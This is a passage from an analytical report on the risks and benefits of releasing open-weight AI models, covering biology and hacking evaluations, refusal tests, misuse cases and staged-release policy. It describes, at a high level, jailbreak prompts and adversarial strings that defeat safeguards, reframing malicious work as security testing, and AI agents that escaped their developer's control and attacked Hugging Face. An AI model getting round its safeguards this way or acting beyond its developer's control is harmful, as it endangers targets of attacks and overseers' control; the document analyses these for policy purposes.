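Although both studies tested models of about the same age, a company could cite Zhang and colleagues to cause alarm or Hong and colleagues to reassure people. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question, although SecureBio helped develop some of the tests that AI companies rely on. The laboratory trial is better evidence about the risk that a novice will produce a virus. The computer results may be more relevant to the risk from an experienced biologist who needs advice outside his field, because he already has the practical skill.

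Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If closed models were that permissive in 2025, an open model with the same knowledge would have added less to what attackers could do than its abilities suggest. The companies that make closed models may have improved their safeguards since then, which would raise the marginal risk of open models even if open models stayed the same.

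Both trials used models from 2025, and later open models are more capable. GLM-5.2 became available for anyone to download in June 2026, and CAISI judged it about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Repeating the laboratory trial with GLM-5.2 might therefore show a larger effect, especially if newer models recommend the wrong materials less often.

### Testing an open model at its worst

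Testing a model as released can underestimate what attackers could do with it, because they can train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. The fine-tuned version still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better than existing open models at some biology tasks, but OpenAI concluded that the release would not substantially advance what open models could do.

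A developer is well placed to run such a test because it knows its own model better than most attackers do. But OpenAI could test only the training methods available in 2025, and an attacker can try later ones on the same weights. The comparison with other open models also shows how the baseline moves, because gpt-oss, once released, became part of the baseline for the next model.

The RAND researchers who removed open models' safeguards in 2026 also compared those models with leading closed ones. Steph Guerra said in a RAND interview that the open and closed models' capabilities were "quite comparable". If so, the biological risk from open models depends less on how far they lag behind closed ones than on how much any model can help an attacker.

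In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, and that she was more concerned about open biological tools and data, including those from universities. A specialised design tool may help a trained biologist more than a chatbot does, but all the trials described above tested general-purpose language models.

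CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count as compliance, even though the laboratory trial suggests that such an answer could waste weeks of a novice's work.

### How far open models lag in hacking

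A cyberattack takes place on computers, so researchers can test much more of it directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared each open model with earlier closed models to find which ones it matched.

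AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each a single technical job such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how a piece of software operates. They ranged from tasks for people with general technical knowledge to tasks for people with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at every task.

The other test used a simulated company network, which AISI calls a cyber range. The model had to plan and carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 computers without human help. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

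| Open model | On narrow tasks, about equal to | On the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 5 months earlier | Fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded from these results that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind. In its internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The 4-to-7-month range understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the most capable hacking model of its time, so V4-Pro was more than 7 months behind on the simulated network.

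AISI considers the narrow tasks better evidence than the network test because it has many more of them. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

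For some attackers, a model's cost may matter as much as its ability. At advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. But repeated attempts help only when the model fails by chance, not when it can't do a step at all.

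AISI warns against applying its 4-to-7-month estimate to other fields, since it tested only hacking. This matters because people often quote a single figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones. A developer can concentrate its training on programming and security, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer works. Biology offers fewer quick checks, so an open model could be close to the frontier in hacking and far behind in biology.

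### A short lag can still be a large gap

CAISI reached a similar estimate using different tests, finding GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. Newer closed models scored better on these tests. In one, a model receives a vulnerable version of Chrome's engine and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. This resembles attacks on people who are slow to install patches. Another test consists of difficult puzzles from a university's security training platform.

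| Model | Share of exploit goals achieved | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

GLM-5.2 achieved just over a third as many exploit goals as Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. This gap is consistent with the four-month lag because closed models improved unusually quickly that spring. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that two later closed models nearly completed the simulated attack on which GLM-5.2 had stalled.

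CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions may block the same work. The table therefore overstates what an attacker gains by choosing a closed model over an open one.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same difference between short and long tasks that AISI had found. GLM-5.2 was roughly comparable to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but less reliable. It solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, although it often completed the early stages. A skilled attacker could take over where the model stopped, so these results suggest that GLM-5.2 helps skilled attackers more than beginners working alone.

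Results also depend on whether a developer could have trained its model on the test. Z.AI said GLM-5.2's programming ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Estimates based on public tests may therefore understate how far open models lag behind the frontier.

The four-month lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has an open model of similar ability. That is longer than the 90 days researchers have traditionally given software makers to fix a flaw, but so many reported flaws are still unpatched that a lot of software will not be ready. The lag may already be shorter. In August, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model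 is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### SaferAI's test of refusals

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

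GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of SaferAI's tasks, probably because of how they were worded. Training a model to reject openly criminal requests offers little protection against an attacker who describes the work as ordinary security testing.

SaferAI's result shows that the marginal risk of an open model can be large even when a closed model is more capable. If the closed model won't help and the open one will, the attacker's choice is between GLM-5.2 and older tools. But not all closed models are as strict as Opus 4.7. The Next Web also reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of prompts that got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on many kinds of request. An open model adds less for attackers who can use those prompts, at least until the developers block them.

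Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points out that defenders gain from open models too. GLM-5.2, an open model, helped his company after the July break-in, and he argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since a technology company with its own security engineers can use a new model at once, while a hospital may have to wait until somebody sells it a product.

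### Documented misuse

The best-documented harm from open models is the creation of sexual images of real people, which Kapoor and colleagues judged a considerable harm in 2024. Those cases had identifiable victims, and investigators could often tell what kind of tool had made the images. There is less evidence of harm from hacking with open models.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported a malicious program called LameHug, which used an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to generate commands for collecting information from infected computers. The model's role is clear because the program contained the requests sent to it. The Ukrainian team attributed the attack to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with moderate confidence. The model probably added little, since state hackers could have written such commands themselves. The program also reached the model through an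 online service, whose operator could have blocked the requests.

Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that by June 2026 people on Russian-language forums were discussing how to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Screenshots showed that some had persuaded the model to explain how to get around its limits. These posts show that criminals were interested in the model but do not link it to any particular attack. Baker also said that much of the AI-made malicious code researchers had found was not very good, and that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

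Evidence about terrorism is weaker still. The British organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Three in five models failed, though a single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that open and closed models scored about the same, except for versions with their safeguards removed, all of which failed. The organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

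We can infer less from the absence of more cases about open models than we could about closed ones. CBS News noted that Anthropic could detect the weapons-related misuse of Claude partly because it runs the service. The same users might have left no record with a downloaded model. The code or text a model produces usually doesn't identify the model either, so investigators may never learn that an open model was involved.

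A lack of cases would not prove that the risk is low, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and the most capable open models are recent. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an event as yet to come, and made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen.

### The whole path and the number of attacks

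No study has measured how much a model increases the chance of completing an attack from beginning to end. In biology, no ethical experiment could measure this, because volunteers would have to make and release a dangerous virus. For this reason, Guerra calls her team's tests "snapshots."

Such results are hard to combine into an overall estimate. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each, so his chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. A model that doubles his chance at one stage raises this to 2 in 100,000, while a model that doubles it at every stage raises it to 32 in 100,000. But if one stage is impossible for him and the model can't help with it, his chance stays at zero however much the model helps with the others. A result for one stage, such as growing cells in a laboratory, is compatible with any of these outcomes.

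No study has measured the effect of releasing an open model on the number of attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that several years of records would show almost nothing about that effect. Cyberattacks are common, but victims do not report all of them, and new open and closed models arrive so often that an increase could have many causes.

The lag between open and closed models might let researchers study how much open models help hackers. If closed models gain an ability in February and open models gain it in June, researchers could check when attacks that depend on it start to increase. A rise in February would suggest that safeguards on closed models had not stopped attackers, while a rise that began only in June would suggest that open models had helped them. Researchers would need to choose an attack that few people could carry out without that ability, and they would need records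 complete enough to date the increase to within a few months.

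## Does the reasoning from viruses and software apply to AI models?

Records of attacks would show only half of what releasing a model does, because defenders download models too. Shevlane and Dafoe compare both halves. In their framework, publishing research favours whichever side gains more ability from it, and that depends on five things:

- whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway
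- whether they can understand it and put it to use
- how many more people start looking for a defence once the research is public
- whether an effective defence exists
- how difficult and expensive it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains why software usually does well on this list. Attackers can often find a flaw without help, so they learn little from its publication. A patch is fairly easy to write, usually removes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates. This account is too optimistic for 2026, when software maintainers can't keep up with the reports they receive, but even a late patch solves the problem for whoever installs it.

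Many people worried that GPT-2 could write convincing false news. Releasing it would help researchers study such text, but no equivalent of a software update could make readers harder to fool. Differences like this led Shevlane and Dafoe to warn against borrowing software's disclosure rules. They argued that AI researchers should learn from several neighbouring fields before writing their own rules, not that publishing AI research always favours attackers.

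Seger and colleagues go further and expect openness to favour attackers more as models become more capable. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use. They say they did not consider the models of 2023 too risky to release.

### Six features compared

| | Virology result | Software flaw | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fix the weakness that an attacker would use? | Partly, with vaccines and drugs | Usually, with a patch | It depends on what the attacker uses the model for |
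| How fast? | Months to years | Days to months, plus the time users take to install the patch | Anything from days to years |
| Who can use the release? | People with a laboratory and the skill to work in it | Skilled attackers, and many others once somebody packages an exploit | Anyone with suitable hardware, including some beginners |
| Can anyone recall it? | No | No, but a patch removes most of its value to attackers | No, and the copies keep working |
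| Are there substitutes? | Sometimes, if another laboratory has the same result | Other flaws, or another finder of the same one | Closed models and rival open ones |
| How broad are the benefits? | Usually one disease or field | Users of one program | Almost any work that people do on a computer |

### One model, several weaknesses

CAISI, the US testing centre, tried GLM-5.2 on both browser exploits and biology questions. If somebody uses the model to attack Chrome, Google can patch the weakness in its program and send the patch to most users automatically. But if somebody uses it to help prepare a virus, the weakness is in the human immune system, and a vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered before it can strengthen people's immunity.

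Dario Amodei made this argument in his July 2026 post for Anthropic. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded Covid-19 vaccines. This slightly understates how fast the vaccines were developed, since regulators authorised the first ones within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. But delivering billions of doses took much longer, and millions of people died in the meantime.

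Amodei's claim about attackers is less certain than his claim about defenders. In the 2025 laboratory trial, most novices with AI models failed to finish the work even though the researchers supplied the equipment and materials. His argument is about models more capable than those, and nobody has repeated the trial with one.

Fraud requires yet another kind of defense. Seger and colleagues cite a report that scammers stole $35 million from a Japanese firm by cloning an executive's voice. No software patch can stop an employee from trusting a familiar voice, but a company can require staff to call back before sending money. It could adopt that rule in a day, though persuading millions of companies to do so would take far longer.

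Software's disclosure rules apply fairly well to a model's hacking ability. A developer can warn software makers about the vulnerabilities the model finds, give them time to write patches, and then release the model. The same approach works badly for biology, because the developer might have to wait years for a vaccine and would not know which virus an attacker would choose.

### Fixing the model instead

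A developer can also try to correct the model, for instance by training it to refuse more requests. Users of ordinary software have a good reason to install a security update, because it protects them. But Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a model often removes an ability. Criminals therefore have a reason to keep the old version, and so do people who use an image generator to make nude art.

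Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of text that defeated the models' safeguards. The same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The weakness was like a patchable software flaw in the closed models, but in the open ones it was closer to a forever day, a flaw that stays unpatched. The rules for disclosing flaws therefore work better for closed AI models than for open ones.

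### Who can use the release, and for how long

Someone who downloads a model gets most of what its developer paid for, whereas someone who reads a virology paper still needs a laboratory. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, while renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour, or less than $100 for a full day. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some newer models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device.

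Access to a model's weights can also be restricted somewhat after release. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that most people would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud servers, and that a US ban could cover both. A ban would make the model harder to find for people who had not yet downloaded it. It would do little about existing copies on private machines, and a determined attacker is more likely than most people to have kept one.

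The argument for withholding a model applies mainly when it would be the most capable open model in some dangerous field. Hedlin lists four Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open models. If an American company withholds a model that is no better than these, an attacker loses almost nothing. If its model is clearly better at something dangerous, attackers have no open substitute until a rival catches up, which in hacking has recently taken months.

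### How much good a release does

A society can reasonably accept more risk from a broadly useful model than from a single paper. In the earlier example, the virologist's paper saved 10 lives a year, which could justify raising the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by at most 1 in a million. If a model's many uses together save 200 lives a year, they could justify raising that chance by up to 1 in 50,000.

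But many of the people who benefit could have used a closed model. If open weights save only 20 of those 200 lives, the acceptable increase in risk drops to 1 in 500,000. Supporters of open models often ask critics to count only the marginal risk of a release, and the same rule should apply to its benefits.

Counting lives also misses most of the benefits, which are more mundane. Brookings cites the "harness", the software around a model that adapts it to a particular job. The developer of a closed model will build only a few of these, while anyone can build one for an open model. In a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

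A developer usually has to release all of a model's abilities or none of them, whereas a virologist can publish one paper and withhold another. Improvements in methods such as removable modules could make it easier to release a model that helps with programming but not with virology.

### Is a model more like a compiler than a finding?

A compiler turns a programmer's code into a form that a computer can run. Criminals use compilers to produce malicious software, but nobody proposes restricting compilers for that reason. Farahany, a law professor, made the same point in a class on open-weight models. She held up a paperclip, which can hold papers together or puncture somebody's neck, and asked whether it was a weapon or an office supply.

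The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, concludes that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". It gives examples of technologies that people were too quick to attack. In 2000, Microsoft's chief executive said that Linux, the free operating system, had "the characteristics of communism". In the 1990s, American officials treated strong encryption as a threat because criminals could use it. Linux now runs much of the internet, encryption protects bank payments, and Microsoft campaigns for open weights.

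These examples show that officials and rival companies can exaggerate a danger, and that having a harmful use is a poor reason to ban something. But the comparison with a compiler is limited, because a capable model can help design a program, whereas a compiler only translates one that its user has already designed. A laboratory instrument is useless to someone who can't operate it, but a model can explain how to operate it step by step. The possible harm also differs, since a person with a paperclip might kill one other person, which makes H in the virologist's formula one.

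Punishing conduct works reasonably well against fraud, which is common enough for the police to catch some offenders and deter others. It works much less well against someone who would start a pandemic, because no punishment could make up for the deaths and the attacker might not expect to survive. The July 2026 US policy on gain-of-function research also regulates conduct more than code, since it exempts most computational work and applies when scientists propose to make the biological agent. But it relies on scientists applying for grants and describing their plans, which an attacker would not do.

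### Concentration of power

If only a few companies can offer the most capable models, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) argues that this is a security problem as well as an economic one, because a failure at one company could affect everyone who depends on it. Open weights clearly help with prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can sell access to an open model, and that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

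Seger and colleagues divide the "democratisation" of AI into four parts: who develops it, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. They think open weights help most with development, because outsiders can modify a model without paying to train one, and least with governance, because most of the public still has no say in what the companies build. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, also doubt that open weights alone can fully democratise AI or make it accountable.

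Releasing weights can also make a company more powerful. Outside programmers improve its model for free, it can use their best ideas in its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. Seger and colleagues therefore expected open-source communities to put only limited pressure on the largest companies. By 2026, however, cheaper Chinese open models were putting pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Because companies rather than volunteers made those models, both observations can be true.

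Seger and colleagues suggest other ways to spread power, including citizens' assemblies, publicly chosen boards and taxes on AI profits. They also note that people can benefit from a model without having a copy. For example, a trusted laboratory could use a restricted model to discover drugs that everyone could then use. These arrangements depend on companies and governments keeping their promises. The irreversibility that makes a mistaken release dangerous also protects users, who can keep running a downloaded copy if the company later changes its terms.

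Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. He argues that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army and security services. Open weights would do little to stop that, though they would give other countries models to defend themselves with.

A company that decides whether to release a model's weights exercises power over everyone who would bear the risk, and people who object have no vote. Concern about unaccountable companies is therefore a reason to give outsiders more influence over these decisions, as Seger and colleagues recommend, but it does not show that a company should always release the weights.

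### Research on safety

How much outside researchers need the weights depends on what they are studying. Those measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers can usually send questions through the developer's service. Testing a new way to train better behaviour requires modifying the model, which some developers allow through their service within limits. Researchers studying how the model works internally need nearly full access to it.

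Limited access can make research worse even when it doesn't prevent it. Seger and colleagues describe a team studying the effects of a particular kind of training. The team left out a comparison between two families of OpenAI models because it couldn't tell whether they differed only in that training. Developers can also influence research through what they permit, and may favour scientists whose projects suit them.

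Even with the weights, many academic researchers can't afford to run the largest models, and some behaviour appears only in those. Having more people look for problems also doesn't always reveal new ones. When OpenAI offered prizes for reports of safety failures in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned little that its own testers had not already found. The participants could only question the model, though, and might have found more if they had had the weights.

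The industry letter argues that a broad community with access to weights can find weaknesses and develop safeguards. This is true in general, since much of what researchers know about how easily safeguards fail comes from experiments on open models. But a better safeguard protects the next model, and people who want to misuse the current one will keep the version without it. Open weights are therefore most useful for safety research when the model is capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to cause great harm.

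### Hugging Face and its defenders

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in is the best-known example of defenders needing open weights. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted AI agents to work out from it what had happened, which passwords and other credentials the intruder had touched, and which actions were decoys.

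To do this, they had to send large amounts of real attack code to closed models, which triggered the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. With GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines, the work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

The OpenAI agents behind the attack ran on several models, including one that the company had not yet released. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese open model had helped with the defence. Keeping weights private clearly does not prevent every attack. But withholding weights is meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model, and here the developer lost control of its own agents, so the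 case is weak evidence about whether withholding achieves that.

The case doesn't prove that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', although people also cite it for that. GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the models behind the attack, since CAISI had judged it about equal to a closed model from the previous December. It helped because it would do the work and Hugging Face could run it privately. A closed developer could also have provided a model that would do the work, by checking Hugging Face's identity in advance and lifting the block. Privacy would have been harder to match, because using a closed model usually means sending data to somebody else's servers.

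Hugging Face has an interest in the debate because its business depends on sharing open models. Even so, it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model tested and ready before an attack. That is good advice for a technology company, but many hospitals and small firms have neither the hardware nor the staff to follow it. One reader commented that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 for this work, but gave no test results. Somebody would still have to know what to ask the model.

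### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The letter appeared a few days after Hugging Face's report, but its immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and the letter urged them not to restrict open weights. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to the programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Amodei published his reply on 27 July.

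| Subject | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access, competition and customers' control | Open weights improve all three | Agrees, though on competition only "for some use cases" |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and open models strengthen defence | Broad access could just as easily help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Safeguards | Outsiders can find weaknesses and develop protections | Openness does not necessarily make this easier |
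| Risks of open weights | "Real and distinct": the developer loses control, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse | Potentially higher than for closed models, because nobody can easily monitor or withdraw them |
| Closed models | Not inherently safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't see | Should face the same mandatory tests |
| Distillation | A normal technique, but targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees about targeted laws and wants a crackdown on large operations |
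| A ban on open weights | Opposes it, along with other "premature restrictions" | Opposes it, but wants safety tests before any sufficiently capable model comes out |

The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry special risks, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *Responsibility follows control*, written by a supporter of open weights, says the two sides disagree mainly about when the risks justify restricting a release, and whether restriction would improve safety or mostly concentrate power.

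Neither document offers much evidence on attack and defence. The letter argues from the success of open-source software, an inference that Shevlane and Dafoe warned against. Its argument is reasonable for hacking, where Hugging Face's experience supports it and software makers can write patches, but it never mentions biology. Amodei's main example is biology, where his argument is strongest, and he says little about how open models might help people defend computers.

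They also disagree about timing. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when a company can correct its product afterwards. With open weights, the harm may become clear only after thousands of people have copies, so testing beforehand matters more than it does for a closed model.

Amodei wants the same testing requirement for open and closed models, but it would probably be harder for open models to meet. A closed model could pass because a filter blocks its dangerous answers, while an open model would have to pass without the filter, since users can remove it. That difference would be justified because it reflects how people can use each model, but developers of open models would be right to say the rule isn't neutral in practice. In his post, Amodei doesn't specify what should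 happen to a model that fails.

### What each side has to sell

Both sides could gain commercially from winning this argument. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and many of the letter's backers would like Anthropic and OpenAI to have less power over the market. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers if a free one is good enough.

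Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei denied it. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei's denial that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open weights could still be accurate if the company lobbied for narrower measures, such as the crackdown on distillation that he publicly supports.

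Commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. It also makes some concessions more believable, because they go against that interest. The letter's signatories had little to gain by admitting that altered models are hard to trace. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei acknowledged a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, but argued against one. His reason was that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so a ban on use by those businesses wouldn't affect attackers.

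### When the greater risk is restriction

In an article written after the Hugging Face break-in, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the greater risk "right now" was the harm to innovation and liberty if the government favoured closed models over open ones. It cited a January 2026 study in which open models performed at more than 90% of closed models' level. That figure supports Cato's claim that open models are useful, but it also means attackers can get most of a closed model's ability without its developer's supervision. The article discusses cybersecurity only briefly and does not discuss biology. It also wrongly names Claude as the attacker in the Hugging Face case, when Claude models were among those that refused to help.

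Cato's argument is much stronger against a ban on all open models than against withholding a particular model that has failed a test. Most open models are not the most capable in any dangerous field, so restricting them would lose their benefits for almost no gain in security. Seger and colleagues would agree about those models, since their recommendation covers only highly capable models that pose a significant threat. Even a model that is too dangerous to release this year could become safe to release later, once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find or countries have better defences against the diseases it could help someone spread.

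## Partial release: delayed, staged and vetted access

A developer has three main options between publishing a model and keeping it secret: delaying the release, releasing it in stages, or giving access only to vetted users. Each depends on someone doing a particular job. Delay, for example, makes a dangerous model safer to release only if defenders prepare in the meantime.

| Option | What the developer does | What has to happen |
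|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds the model back for a fixed time | Defenders must get the model early and use the time |
| Staging | Releases weaker versions first | Somebody must watch for harm and be willing to stop |
| Vetting | Gives the model only to approved users | Somebody must choose the users and cut off those who misuse it |

Delaying a model's public release does little if nobody outside the company has the model during the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used programs, that maintainers can fix 20 a day, and that the developer waits 14 days before release. If maintainers get the model on day 0, they fix 280 flaws before attackers get it. If everybody gets it on day 14, all 1,000 flaws are still there when attackers start looking.

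### GPT-2 in four sizes

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the largest one to mass-produce false news and spam. It published the others over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

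*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned between the stages of GPT-2's release. OpenAI gave outside research groups the larger versions before the public could download them. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's articles, the 355-million-parameter version scored about 6.1 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.7 and the full version 6.9, so the last increase in size added little. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also monitored online discussion, and by November it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

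Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get publicity, and complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. In August 2019 two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full version, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI withheld its version for about ten more weeks, even though people could already get the copy.

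The lack of misuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release doesn't show that staging prevented any, because there would also have been none if the model were harmless. But staging made sense as an experiment, because GPT-2's writing improved gradually with size and each version gave some indication of what the next could do.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

Each stage of GPT-2's release ended with weights that anyone could download. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep the system and let people interact with it under controls. Some controls limit what users can do with the system, and others stop users from copying or modifying it, since anyone who could do that could remove the limits. A company can apply both kinds if it offers a model through its own website, whereas a licence attached to downloaded weights relies on users to follow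 its terms.

Solaiman (2023), who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, argued in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the choice between "open" and "closed" leaves out most of what developers do. She described six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only a description | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
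| Hosted | A website where they can use the model | Midjourney |
| Cloud or programming interface | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | The weights, code and training data | BLOOM |

At more open levels, more outsiders can study the model, but the developer has less control over its use. Staging fits awkwardly in the list because it describes how a developer moves between levels rather than a level of access. The step from the fourth level to the fifth needs the most care because it is the first that a developer can't reverse.

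### GLM-5.3: early access for security partners

When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. In the meantime, selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments, Axios reported.

It is less clear whether ordinary customers could use the model during the wait. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the model as available through Z.ai's paid subscriptions and API, with the weights to be released later. If so, a criminal could have paid to use the model immediately, but Z.ai could have seen his requests and closed his account.

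The reason for the delay was the model's hacking ability. Z.ai gives these results in its model card, *GLM-5.3*:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming known flaws in source code (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Exploiting known flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| Exploits built within six hours, out of 869 tasks (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

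The reporters Baptista and Chen noted that nobody had independently verified the scores. The scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws, but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. However, it had improved much more at turning flaws into attacks than at finding them.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, yet the model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. OpenAI's approach to GPT-2, which was to release smaller versions first, would therefore have given no warning. GLM-5.2 was already public and just as large, but its use could not have shown how dangerous GLM-5.3 would be.

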